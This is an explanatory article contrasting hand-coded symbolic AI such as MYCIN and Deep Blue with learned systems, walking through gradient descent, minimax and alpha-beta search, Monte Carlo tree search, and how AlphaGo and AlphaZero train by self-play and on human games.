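# Rule-based AI, learned AI and training on human behaviour

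## What do people mean by old-fashioned AI and learned AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make machines do things that people need intelligence to do, such as diagnosing an illness or playing chess. Researchers have taken two main approaches. In the older one, people write what they know into the program by hand, as facts, rules and procedures. The Computer History Museum describes this as the primary form of AI from the 1950s through the 1990s. In the other, machine learning, people write a procedure that adjusts numbers inside the program until its outputs fit a body of data or earn a high score. Machine learning is nearly as old as the first approach, but the historian Hansen Hsu writes in *AI and Play, Part 2* (2020) that it stayed outside the mainstream until the 2000s and that most work in AI moved to it after 2012.

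### The old-fashioned kind

The philosopher John Haugeland coined the name "good old-fashioned AI", or GOFAI, in his 1985 book *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea*. He used it for theories which hold that people deal with things intelligently because they can think about them reasonably, sometimes unconsciously, and that thinking reasonably amounts to an automatic, internal manipulation of symbols. A symbol here is a discrete token with a definite meaning, much like a word. The rules for manipulating symbols depend only on their form, so a pupil can multiply out brackets in algebra without knowing what *x* stands for.

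Haugeland, interviewed by Pagondiotis in *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility* (2006), said the researchers wanted to achieve the general, flexible intelligence of ordinary people. They thought it consisted of a lot of factual knowledge about the world and an ability to reason from that knowledge to conclusions and decisions. He called the programme "old-fashioned" because by the mid-1980s it had begun to lose its dominance, and many younger scientists were turning to "connectionist" systems, now called neural networks.

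Haugeland's definition is close to one half of an earlier and bolder claim, the physical symbol system hypothesis. In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), Newell and Simon defined a physical symbol system as a machine that holds symbols (physical patterns), builds them into larger expressions, and runs processes that create, modify, copy and destroy those expressions. An expression can stand for an object in the world or for a process that the machine can then carry out. They proposed that such a system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system. "Sufficient" means that people could organise any large enough physical symbol system to show general intelligence. Newell and Simon presented this as an empirical hypothesis, comparable to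 the doctrine in biology that all living things consist of cells, and accepted that it might be false. *Symbolic Behaviour in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) credits the hypothesis with driving decades of GOFAI research.

The hypothesis makes a substantive claim only if a symbol is a token that stands for something. Every digital computer manipulates zeros and ones, so if those counted as symbols, any program would qualify, including neural networks.

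Russell and Norvig use the name more narrowly in *Philosophical Foundations*, a chapter in an older edition of the field's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. They take GOFAI to be the view that a system can produce all intelligent behaviour by reasoning logically from facts and rules about its subject. They were answering the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had argued that no set of rules could capture human behaviour. Russell and Norvig agreed that logical rules never cover every case, but they thought this counted against only one way of programming computers. They joked that Dreyfus would have sold fewer copies of a book called "What First-Order Logical Rule-Based Systems Without Learning Can't Do". The phrase "without learning" adds a restriction that is missing from Haugeland's two claims, which concern how thinking works and leave open where the symbols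 and rules came from.

"GOFAI" is now often used more loosely. Hsu applies it to all the older approaches in which people programmed knowledge and rules in advance, including the advice-giving programs known as expert systems. These are the usual example of old-fashioned AI, but Haugeland, who invented the term, chose not to discuss them because their makers did not claim to be applying any psychology. McCarthy (1987), in *Review of John Haugland's Artificial Intelligence*, quotes this explanation and counts the omission among the mistakes in Haugeland's book. People still dispute how broadly the label applies.

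### How an expert system reaches a conclusion

*The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* describes an expert system as having two main parts. The knowledge base is a store of facts and rules about some subject, and the inference engine is the program that applies them. MYCIN itself, which a team at Stanford University developed in the 1970s, advised doctors on bacterial infections and on the drugs to treat them with. Van Melle, in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, prints one of its rules, which in slightly plainer words runs:

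> **If** the organism is gram-negative, **and** it is rod-shaped, **and** it is anaerobic, **then** there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that it is *Bacteroides*.

"Gram-negative" is a result of a staining test that sorts bacteria into two broad groups, and anaerobic bacteria grow without oxygen. The 0.6 is a certainty factor, a medical expert's rating of how strongly the evidence supported the conclusion, on a scale from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true).

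The conclusion of one rule can serve as the condition of another. Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* gives a second rule that uses the conclusion of the first: if the organism is *Bacteroides*, recommend a drug from a list that starts with clindamycin and chloramphenicol (0.99 each) and ends with carbenicillin (0.27). Together, the two rules lead from three laboratory findings to a choice of drug.

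An inference engine can run such a chain forwards, from the data to whatever follows from them. MYCIN mostly ran it backwards. It started from the goal of recommending a treatment and retrieved the rules relevant to that goal. Each fact those rules needed then became a new goal. If no rule could supply a fact, the program asked the doctor. For most laboratory results, it asked first and used rules only if the doctor did not know. MYCIN also carried uncertainty from a rule's conditions to its conclusion. In one of Shortliffe's examples, a rule's three conditions hold with certainties of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6. The premise as a whole gets the lowest of the three, 0.6, and the program weakens the conclusion to match.

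By 1978 MYCIN had almost 500 rules. Typically a medical expert stated a piece of knowledge in English and a programmer turned it into code. A doctor could type WHY to find out why the program needed a piece of information, and MYCIN would print the rule it was trying to apply. Anyone could trace its advice back to sentences that a person had written.

### Learning with one weight, and with billions

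In a learned system nobody writes the rule. Suppose that a program has to predict how many minutes a courier will need for a delivery, given the distance in kilometres. It multiplies the distance by a single adjustable number, a weight called *w*:

prediction = *w* × distance

Suppose *w* starts at 3. In the company's records, a 2 km delivery took 10 minutes. The program predicts 3 × 2 = 6 minutes, which is 4 minutes too low.

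To correct the weight, the learning algorithm needs a measure of how bad the prediction was, called the loss. A common choice is half the square of the error, here ½ × (6 − 10)² = 8. The algorithm then works out the slope of the loss, meaning how fast the loss rises or falls as *w* increases, and moves *w* a small step downhill. This is gradient descent. For this loss the slope is the error times the distance, (6 − 10) × 2 = −8. The minus sign shows that a larger *w* would give a smaller loss. With a step size of 0.1, the correction is:

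new *w* = 3 − 0.1 × (−8) = 3.8

The prediction rises to 7.6 and the shortfall drops from 4 minutes to 2.4. Another round brings *w* to 4.28 and the shortfall to 1.44. Each round leaves 60% of the previous error, so *w* approaches 5, which fits this record exactly. With a step size above 0.5, each round would overshoot so far that the error grew. Real records are inconsistent because of traffic, stairs and lost keys, so no single *w* fits them all. Gradient descent then settles near a value of *w* that keeps the average loss low.

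A modern neural network applies the same correction to billions of weights. It consists of layers of simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and passes a result to the next layer. An algorithm called backpropagation starts from the error at the output and works back through the layers, finding the slope for every weight in one pass. Researchers were already training networks this way in the 1980s. Hsu attributes the breakthrough of 2012 to the later arrival of very large collections of labelled data and of graphics chips, which are good at the arithmetic involved.

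The courier weight has an obvious meaning, five minutes per kilometre, but one weight among billions rarely means much by itself, because the network's behaviour comes from all of them acting together. The network has no line, like MYCIN's rule about *Bacteroides*, that a programmer could simply edit. Many different settings of the weights can also fit the same training examples about equally well and still give different outputs on inputs that the examples did not cover.

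People still design much of a learned AI system by choosing the network's layout, the loss function, the step size and the training data.

### Reward, policy and the two meanings of "value"

The recorded delivery time of 10 minutes was a training signal, the information a learning algorithm uses to determine which way to change the weights. That signal was a correct answer. For many tasks, nobody can supply a correct answer, but the outcome can be scored. In reinforcement learning, which is used for such tasks, the program acts and a number called the reward scores the outcome. The reward is just a quantity in the formula that updates the weights, not a treat.

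The policy is the part of the system that assigns probabilities to actions. For example, a policy that chooses a courier's route across town might start by giving each of two routes a probability of 50%. If it picks the first route and the courier arrives on time, the reward is 1, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the probability of that choice, perhaps to 62%. A late arrival earns 0 and, in the simplest version of the method, changes nothing. Over many trips, the policy comes to favour the route that is more often on time, although no one labelled either route as the right one.

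Reinforcement learning also uses the word "value" in a technical sense, which causes confusion. The value of a situation is the expected total reward from that point on. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had a policy network to choose moves and a value network to predict which player would win. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, a position with a 70% chance of winning has a value of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4.

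In ordinary speech, values are what people care about, such as honesty or the welfare of their children. Hsu uses both senses in one essay. After describing the value network, Hsu remarks that in real life people sometimes "win" by not winning, because they have "human values other than money or power". AlphaGo's value network estimates a future reward, and the reward was for winning at Go, so it has no bearing on values of that kind. If the reward had depended on how kind people judged a move to be, the same sort of network would have estimated future kindness ratings. What people care about has to enter a system like this through the training signal, whatever its networks are called.

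### Two separate questions

Whether people wrote part of a system or an algorithm learned it is one question. If an algorithm learned it, whether the signal came from people is another. A single contrast between hand-written logic and systems that learn from people combines the two questions.

MYCIN's rules had no training signal, but they were full of human judgement, such as the expert's opinion that supplied the 0.6 in the *Bacteroides* rule. The courier weight, by contrast, was learned from measured times.

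A signal can also come from people and still carry very little of what they care about. Large numbers of people working online labelled ImageNet, the collection of pictures behind the 2012 breakthrough. Someone who labels a photograph "cat" is reporting what is in it, and a person who detests cats would give the same label. A restaurant rating, however, depends on what the diner enjoys and thinks worth the money, so two honest diners who ate the same meal can disagree. Both signals are human-derived, but only the restaurant rating is value-laden to any real degree. A rough test is whether the signal would change if the person's preferences changed and the facts stayed the same. The distinction is not sharp, since somebody had to decide which categories were worth labelling, and a label such as "attractive" would count as value-laden.

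The answers can differ between parts of the same system. Arthur Samuel's checkers program of 1959 scored a position by adding up features such as the number of kings and control of the centre, each multiplied by a weight. Samuel wrote in the features, which were of the kind that checkers books discuss, and the program learned the weights. As McCarthy describes it, the program replayed games between masters and adjusted its weights to predict the moves that people considered good. The training signal therefore came from people, though it reflected little of what the masters cared about beyond winning at checkers. The parts Samuel wrote also limited what the program could learn. A single king can trap two enemy pieces against the edge of the board, an advantage that may take 30 moves to have an effect. McCarthy points out that the learned scoring gave this little weight and that the program's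 search couldn't look far enough ahead to find the danger, while human players pick up such things as they play.

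## What was hand-coded in game programs before AlphaZero?

Samuel's checkers program consisted mainly of a procedure that looked ahead through possible moves and a formula that scored the positions it reached. Most strong programs for chess, checkers and Othello kept that design until 2017, when Google DeepMind presented AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. Programmers wrote the look-ahead procedure by hand and usually chose what the formula measured, but from the 1950s onwards some used an algorithm to set how much each measurement counted.

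### Looking ahead

A program has to account for the opponent's replies when it chooses a move, so it can't just aim for the best position it can find. The usual solution is minimax, a method from game theory. Suppose the program has three legal moves and the opponent has three possible replies to each. The program scores the nine resulting positions from its own point of view, so higher numbers are better for it.

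| Program's move | Scores after the opponent's three replies | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 5, 8 | 3 |
| B | −2, 6, 12 | −2 |
| C | 9, 4, 7 | 4 |

Move B could lead to 12, the highest score in the table, but a competent opponent would pick the reply that leads to −2. Minimax therefore rates each move by its lowest score and chooses the move with the highest rating, which is C. In a deeper tree, the program starts from the final positions and works back one level at a time, taking the lowest score on the opponent's turns and the highest on its own.

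The program doesn't need all nine scores. If it goes through the table from top to bottom and left to right, it first finds that A guarantees 3. The first reply to B gives −2, so B can't be worth more than −2, and the program can skip the other replies to B. If it had started with C, it could have rejected A and B after one reply each and needed only five scores. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, gives the starting position the same score as full minimax. It saves the most work when the program examines good moves first.

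Pruning greatly reduces the number of positions a chess program has to examine. According to *A Grandmaster Chess Machine*, by Feng-hsiung Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990), each extra half-move of depth, or ply, multiplies the number of positions by about 38 without pruning and by about six with it. Their machine, Deep Thought, examined 750,000 positions a second. At that speed, searching eight plies would take about 67 days without pruning and a little over two seconds with it.

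A search has to stop somewhere, and the position where it stops can be misleading. If a program looks exactly eight plies ahead, it may count a knight as won when the opponent can win it back on the ninth. Programmers wrote extra rules to deal with this. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) describes a program that normally looked at least three plies ahead, continued if a piece was about to be captured, and stopped at 20 plies because the memory was full. The chess machine Deep Thought also searched further along lines where one side had only one good reply. This once let an earlier version of the machine announce a checkmate within 19 moves.

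In the 1970s, programmers found that each additional ply of search depth added about 200 points to a chess program's rating, on a scale where an average tournament player has about 1500. As a result, much of the effort in computer chess went into faster hardware.

### Scoring a position

Since the search normally stops long before the game ends, the program needs an evaluation function to estimate how good each final position is. The classic form is the kind of weighted sum that Samuel used:

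score = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*f*ₙ

Each *f* is a feature of the position and each *w* is its weight.

Take a chess position in which White has a queen, a rook, a bishop and five pawns, while Black has a queen, a rook, a knight and six pawns. The simple piece values that Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver (2000), in *Learning to Play Chess Using Temporal Differences*, give are 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. That makes 22 points for White and 23 for Black, so White is a pawn behind. However, three pawns shelter White's king and only one shelters Black's. White's rook also stands on an open file, a column with no pawns in its way. Suppose that a programmer makes each extra sheltering pawn worth 0.4 and the open file worth 0.3:

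score = 1 × (22 − 23) + 0.4 × (3 − 1) + 0.3 × (1 − 0) = −1 + 0.8 + 0.3 = +0.1

The function puts White very slightly ahead. If the weight for king safety were 0.2 instead, the score would be −0.3. Changing one number can therefore determine whether the program gives up a pawn to expose the enemy king.

For decades, programmers mostly chose such numbers themselves. In *Tuning evaluation functions by maximizing concordance*, Gomboc, Buro and Marsland describe people who refined their programs over many years, adjusting weights by hand and then playing many games against other programs to see whether the change had helped. Choosing the features was even harder, and people did nearly all of that too. Samuel tried several ways of scoring checkers positions without using the ordinary concepts of the game, and none worked.

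### Learning the weights from play

Samuel did let his program find weights for the features. In the 1959 experiments it learned partly by playing against a copy of itself. The Chessprogramming Wiki's *Automated Tuning* describes how, after each move, the program compared its quick score for the current position with the score it got by looking further ahead, and adjusted the weights to bring the first closer to the second. If the quick score was 2 and the deeper search returned 5, the program changed the weights to raise the quick score. After eight to ten hours of play, it could beat Samuel.

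Self-play improved the program's skill at a task that Samuel had specified in advance. He fixed the rule that having more pieces than the opponent is good, and made a king worth one and a half ordinary pieces. If the sign of the piece count were reversed, he wrote, the program would play "give-away" checkers, and learning would only make it better at giving its pieces away.

Samuel also refused to give the program standard openings or other expert advice on how to play. The program could follow games from checkers books, but in 1959 Samuel gave no special weight to the fact that the printed moves were probably the best ones. The learning from masters' games that McCarthy described became prominent in a later version.

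Gerald Tesauro of IBM took self-play much further with TD-Gammon, a neural network for backgammon. "TD" stands for temporal difference, the gap between two successive predictions. Suppose the network estimates the expected result at 0.55 before a move and at 0.40 after the opponent has replied. The algorithm adjusts the weights to lower the first prediction towards the second. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the second prediction, so over many games the results also affect the predictions for earlier positions.

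*TD-Gammon, a Self-Teaching Backgammon Program, Achieves Master-Level Play* reports on neural networks that started with random weights and were trained entirely through self-play. A network that received only a raw description of the board reached a strong intermediate level. When Tesauro added hand-crafted features based on human knowledge of backgammon to the input, the network came extremely close to the world's best players.

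Other researchers had trouble repeating this success in chess, Othello and Go. Baxter and colleagues point out that backgammon suits the method unusually well. The dice force a program to explore varied positions even if its own choices are repetitive. The original TD-Gammon also competed with people while looking only one ply ahead, whereas a chess program that can't search deeply misses tactics.

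Baxter and colleagues' chess program, KnightCap, combined temporal-difference learning with a deep search. They started it with sensible piece values and every other weight at zero, then let it play people and other programs on internet chess servers. Its rating rose from 1650 to 2150, about the level of a human master, in three days and 308 games. They thought playing real opponents was the main reason, since self-play tended to settle too early on a narrow style. Faster programs that searched more deeply still beat it easily.

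Logistello, an Othello program, was the strongest example of learned weights inside a traditional search program. Buro (2000) describes its evaluation function in *Improving Heuristic Mini-Max Search by Supervised Learning*. Buro experimented to choose a set of board patterns, such as the edges, diagonals and corners. An edge has eight squares, each of which is black, white or empty, so there are 3⁸ = 6,561 ways to fill it. A table held a separate weight for each arrangement, and the program looked up and added the weights for all the patterns on the board. It used different tables at different stages of the game.

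Logistello had about 1.2 million weights, too many to set by hand. Buro fitted them by least squares to several million positions from games that the program played against itself, each labelled with its true minimax value or an approximation of it. The program used alpha-beta search and features that a person had selected, but its weights were fitted without human games. In August 1997, running on an ordinary PC, it beat the human world champion, Takeshi Murakami, by six games to nil.

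### Learning the weights from experts' moves

Programmers could also use records of expert play to set the weights. For each position, the record shows which move the expert made, and the rules determine which other moves were legal. An algorithm can then look for weights that score the chosen move above the others.

Samuel used this approach in the second version of the checkers program. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967) reported that the program had improved greatly but still could not outplay checkers masters. Samuel was more critical in an unpublished epilogue, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1980), where he recalled that even players below master level had found weaknesses and steered the program into positions that it played very badly. The method treated the experts' moves as the best ones but gave the program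 no access to the experts' reasons. Samuel called the resulting improvement "more a triumph of brute speed" than a sign that the procedure had much merit.

Tesauro had also worked with expert moves before TD-Gammon. In *Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training* (1988), he argued that asking an expert to score every possible move was slow and unnatural, because experts don't think that way. It was easier to record the expert playing. Tesauro played both sides of 400 backgammon games and trained networks on pairs of positions, one resulting from his preferred move and the other from a move he rejected. The network had to output 1 if the first position was better and 0 if the second was.

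An ordinary network trained like this might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Tesauro prevented this by building his network from two matching halves. Each half reduced one position to a single number, and the network compared positions only by these numbers, so its preferences could not form a circle. The network therefore learned a score for each position, although Tesauro never supplied any. Developers of language models later used much the same format when they asked people to choose between two answers.

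Comparison training worked better than Tesauro's earlier method, which trained a network on numerical scores for individual moves. On the largest and hardest class of positions, the new system's choices matched Tesauro's 65% of the time, up from 58%, with about 300 weights instead of 8,000. It also played better, beating Gammontool, a commercial program, in 64% of games, up from 59%. Against Tesauro himself, it won about 42% of games.

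The chess machine Deep Thought began as a project of graduate students at Carnegie Mellon University. In 1988 it became the first machine to beat a grandmaster in a major tournament, defeating the former world title contender Bent Larsen. Its evaluation function had roughly 100 adjustable parameters. To set them, the team collected 868 grandmaster games and looked at the winners' moves. The team assumed that the position after a winner's move should score higher than the positions after the moves the winner had rejected. If a grandmaster passed up a free pawn to break open the opponent's king position, for example, the fit would tend to raise the weight for king safety relative to the value of a pawn. The fitting program then found the weights that best satisfied all these comparisons, again by minimising the squared errors.

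Gomboc and colleagues recount that the team found maximising agreement with the grandmasters was "not really the same thing" as playing more strongly. The number of matching moves usually kept rising for 20 to 30 rounds of fitting, but the weights that produced the strongest play tended to appear after only 10 to 15. Further fitting also pushed the scores of good and bad moves closer together, which made the machine's play more erratic, and the team had to add a correction that kept the scores apart.

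There are several likely reasons for the gap. Many positions have more than one good move, so a program may choose a different move from the grandmaster's that is just as good. A grandmaster may also choose a move because of a tactic several moves deep, which the tuning searches could miss because they looked only three plies ahead, with some extra checking of captures. The fit could then attribute the move to an unrelated feature of the position. The 868 games also contained too few examples of rare features to set their weights reliably.

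Agreement with experts was still a useful guide. Hsu and colleagues judged the automatically tuned function about as good as the hand-tuned functions of the leading academic programs, though probably worse than those of the best commercial machines. Anantharaman (1997), a member of the original team, later tuned a software version of Deep Thought to match the moves of human masters. Starting from the best earlier weights, this tuning gained 34 rating points, which means the new version would be expected to score about 55% against the old one. However, when the developers of the checkers program Chinook tried Deep Thought's approach in 1990, the resulting weights did not perform as well as the ones they had set by hand.

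Experts can also judge positions directly. In *Evaluation Function Tuning via Ordinal Correlation*, Gomboc, Marsland and Buro (2004) used 649,698 positions from important chess games that qualified annotators had labelled with verdicts such as "White has a clear advantage". They measured how closely a chess program's ranking of the positions matched the annotators', on a scale from −1 (completely reversed) to 1 (identical). Agreement rose from 0.21 with a one-ply search to 0.58 with a seven-ply search. Deeper search makes a program stronger, so agreement with the annotators rises with playing strength, at least over that range. In later work, they used the measure to tune eleven important weights and got a program that played about as well as one with hand-tuned weights.

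### What Deep Blue took from people

Several members of the Deep Thought team moved to IBM, where they built its successor, Deep Blue. It lost a match to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1996 and won the rematch in May 1997 by 3½ to 2½. People often cite it as an example of old-fashioned AI, and much of it fits that description. Deep Blue used alpha-beta search, which it ran in parallel on hundreds of special-purpose chips. Buro puts its speed at 200 million positions a second. Some commentators say that it used Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree selectively and averages the results below each move, but that method dates from 2006.

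Deep Blue's chips could recognise about 8,000 features of a position. The designers chose these features and set most of their weights by hand, with expert help. According to *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, the grandmaster Joel Benjamin worked full-time from August 1996 on testing the machine and developing its chess knowledge.

The weights fitted to the 868 grandmaster games belonged to Deep Thought, not to the Deep Blue machine that won in 1997. The team last used Deep Thought's tuning program in 1988, and the 1997 machine had new chips with a different evaluation function. The team still experimented with weights that would predict grandmasters' moves, and used the results to guide its own design decisions.

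One learning method had a documented effect on the 1997 version of Deep Blue. Tesauro applied comparison training, the method from the backgammon work, to a database of expert chess positions, comparing Deep Blue's scoring with the experts' choices. Gomboc and colleagues report that the comparison showed the 1996 version had given too little weight to king safety. The team raised those weights for the rematch, and later analysis showed that the change had mattered.

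Human games influenced the openings more visibly. Deep Blue had a conventional opening book, a list of a few thousand positions with recommended moves, which took time and chess skill to prepare. It also had an "extended book", compiled automatically from 700,000 grandmaster games. For each move in the early part of these games, a formula combined how often grandmasters had played it, how strong those players were, how recently they had played it and how well they had done. The formula also took into account the exclamation marks and question marks that commentators use to praise or criticise moves. A well-supported move could receive a bonus of up to half a pawn, which made the search more likely to choose it. If the bonus was unusually large, the machine played the move without searching.

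Deep Blue won the second game of the 1997 match. Its first nine moves came from the opening book and the next eight came automatically from the extended book, so its alpha-beta search chose none of these 17 moves. People had written the formula for the extended book, but the choices and judgements it used came from thousands of human games.

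## How does AlphaZero learn, and what is it given?

Like Deep Blue, AlphaZero chooses a move by looking ahead through possible moves and scoring the positions it reaches, but it uses Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) instead of alpha-beta. A neural network does the scoring. It learned from games that the program played against itself, and no programmer specified that an exposed king is a weakness or how many pawns a rook is worth. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe AlphaZero as starting from random play with no knowledge of a game except its rules.

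### Monte Carlo tree search

MCTS came from computer Go, where alpha-beta had worked badly. A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*). Researchers also doubted that any formula could score a Go position well. In 2006 Rémi Coulom's Go program Crazy Stone avoided this problem by using MCTS, which in its basic form needs no evaluation function. MCTS plays quick games from a position to the end, often with random moves, and counts how many each side wins.

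Random games can make a bad move look good. *Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Fu, 2018) illustrates this with a tic-tac-toe position in which X holds two opposite corners, O holds the centre, and it is O's turn. If O takes a third corner, O threatens to complete a diagonal, and only one of X's five possible replies prevents it, so O usually wins against a random opponent. But a competent X wins by taking the last corner, which blocks the diagonal and makes two threats at once. MCTS corrects such mistakes by keeping a tree of the moves it has tried. It runs more of its later simulations on replies that turn out well for X, so the average result of O's corner move falls.

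AlphaZero replaces the random games with its network. For any position, the network outputs a list of move probabilities, **p**, and an expected result, *v*, between −1 (a certain loss) and 1 (a certain win). Each simulation then has three steps:

1. Start at the current position and follow the tree downwards, always taking the move with the highest selection score, until the path reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.
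2. Add that position to the tree and run the network on it once to get its **p** and *v*.
3. Go back up the path. For every move on it, add one to the number of visits and include the new *v* in the average result, *Q*. The sign of *v* flips at each level, since what is good for one player is bad for the other.

The selection score is:

score = *Q* + *c* × *P* × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to this move)

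Here *P* is the network's probability for the move, and *c* is a constant that sets how much the program explores. Suppose that *c* is 1.5 and that the program has run 16 simulations through three moves:

| Move | *P* | Visits | *Q* | Exploration bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| B | 0.3 | 5 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

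The square root of 16 is 4, so the bonus for A is 1.5 × 0.6 × 4 / 11, or about 0.33. The next simulation goes to B, although the network gave A twice the probability. Suppose that simulation reaches a position worth only 0.25 to the player choosing between A, B and C. B's average drops to 0.50 and its score to 0.77, while A's score rises slightly to 0.84, so the following simulation goes to A.

A move's bonus shrinks as the program visits it and slowly grows while the program visits other moves. The network's probabilities therefore largely determine where the simulations go early in a search, while the average results matter more later. The program may still hardly explore a move with a very low probability. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, recalls that this shocked researchers trained in minimax, who had learned that a program must try every move because a harmless-looking one may lead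 to a deep attack.

Minimax and MCTS also combine scores differently. Suppose the opponent has ten replies, all leading to an even game, but the network wrongly scores one of them at −0.8. Minimax uses the score of the reply that looks best for the opponent, so it passes the whole error up the tree. MCTS averages the ten scores, which gives only −0.08. If the reply really were that strong, further simulations would confirm it, the selection rule would send more visits there, and the average would move towards −0.8. Silver and colleagues suggest this is why MCTS suits neural networks, which sometimes make large errors on individual positions.

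### One training cycle

Training starts with random weights, so the first **p** and *v* are meaningless. The program plays a game against itself, running 800 simulations before each move. It then turns the visit counts into new move probabilities, **π**. If moves A, B and C get 240, 520 and 40 visits, **π** is 0.30, 0.65 and 0.05. During training, the program picks its move at random according to these probabilities, which keeps the games varied. It also mixes random noise into the network's probabilities at the start of each search, so that the search may try any legal move. In a match, it plays the most visited move.

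When the game ends, the rules determine the result, *z*: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The program stores every position from the game with its **π** and with *z* from the point of view of the player whose turn it was. Gradient descent, the method that corrected the courier's weight, then adjusts the network to reduce this loss:

loss = (*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p** + a penalty on large weights

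The squared part trains *v*, the network's estimate of the expected result. If *v* = 0.2 and the player went on to win, the squared error is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. Raising *v* to 0.3 would reduce it to 0.49. One game is weak evidence, because a player can lose from a good position, but over many games *v* settles near the average result.

The logarithm term trains the move probabilities. It multiplies each search probability by the logarithm of the network's probability for the same move, adds up the results and reverses the sign. With **p** at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and **π** at 0.30, 0.65 and 0.05, the term is about 1.05. If **p** shifted to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the term would fall to 0.92. Its minimum is 0.79, when **p** equals **π**. Gradient descent lowers the term by moving probability from A, the network's first choice, to B, the move the search favoured.

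The penalty is the sum of the squares of all the weights, multiplied by a small constant. It discourages extreme weights that would fit the stored games too closely.

The program uses the adjusted network in its next games, and the cycle repeats. For chess, AlphaZero played 44 million games in about nine hours. It used 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips, called TPUs, to play these games and further chips to train the network.

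### Why the search can train the network

The network can improve by learning from a search that it guides itself, because the search adds information that the network's first guess lacks. The program applies the rules exactly to compute the position that a sequence of moves leads to, and it evaluates hundreds of later positions instead of one.

Suppose the network gives a probability of 5% to a move that wins the opponent's queen three moves later. Once a simulation reaches the capture, the values along this path rise, more simulations follow it, and the search might end with 70% of its visits on the move. Training then raises the network's probability for that move. In a similar position later, the search starts with the good move and can use its simulations to explore what happens after the queen is won.

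At first, the network's values are noise, and a search that relies on them is not much better. The results of finished games still provide information, because the rules determine who won. Near the end of a game, some simulations also reach checkmate, and the program scores those exactly. As the network learns about final positions, its values become more useful a few moves earlier, and this improvement gradually extends back towards the opening.

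Experiments with MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, support this account. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues trained MuZero on the video game Ms. Pac-Man and varied the number of simulations per move during training. More simulations led to much higher scores, although even six per move were enough for rapid improvement. When they replaced the training method with one that used no search, the program learned more slowly and its final score was much lower. They ran these tests on only one game.

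The search does not correct every mistake the network makes. If the network gives a strong move almost no probability, the search may never examine it properly, and training on **π** will then keep that probability low. Self-play also covers only the kinds of position that the program tends to reach, and people have since beaten superhuman Go programs by steering them into strange positions.

### From human games to self-play

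AlphaGo, the first program in this series, learned partly from people. DeepMind trained AlphaGo's policy network on 30 million positions from games on an online Go server. On positions it had not seen, the network's first choice matched the human player's move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system. DeepMind then made a copy of the network and improved it through self-play, with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The copy beat the original in more than 80% of their games.

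When AlphaGo's value network was trained on human games, it memorised them, because successive positions in a game differ by just one stone but share the same final result. Its error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. DeepMind then trained it on 30 million self-play positions, each from a different game, and the two errors became nearly equal, at 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones.

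In the finished AlphaGo, the policy network trained only on human games guided the search better than the stronger copy trained further through self-play. Silver and colleagues (2016) suspected that this was because people consider a variety of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. The search could also overrule the human-trained network. In the second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, AlphaGo played the now famous move 37, which it had rated as extremely unlikely for a human player (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019, *Leveling the Playing Field*).

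DeepMind (2017) wanted to do without human data because, for some problems, such data is too expensive, too unreliable or unavailable. Its next program, AlphaGo Zero, started from random weights and learned only from self-play. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, reports that AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days and then won 100 games to nil against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

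That result alone is weak evidence about the effect of human data, because DeepMind had also changed several other things. AlphaGo Zero used a newer type of neural network and combined the policy and value networks into one. In separate tests, each of these changes added about 600 points to AlphaGo's rating, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

DeepMind also made a fairer comparison. It took a network of the same design and trained it on human games from the Go server, mostly between amateurs. It then tested both networks on professional games:

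| | Trained on human games | Trained by self-play for three days |
|---|---|---|
| Professional moves predicted | 54.3% | 49.0% |
| Error in predicting the winner | 0.207 | 0.177 |
| Playing strength with search | Better at first | Better within 24 hours |

The error runs from 0 to 1, and a network that rated every position as even would score 0.25. The network trained on human games was 5.3 percentage points better at predicting professionals' moves but worse at predicting who would win. The program that used it lost to the self-taught one. Deep Thought's developers had run into the same problem when closer agreement with grandmasters stopped making their machine stronger.

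The comparison shows that self-play produced a better player than imitating these particular games, but it does not rule out human games as a starting point. AlphaGo Master learned first from human games and then from self-play, and it won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, then beat Master 89 games to 11. But Master also used hand-crafted inputs and quick playouts, so the match does not isolate the effect of the human games.

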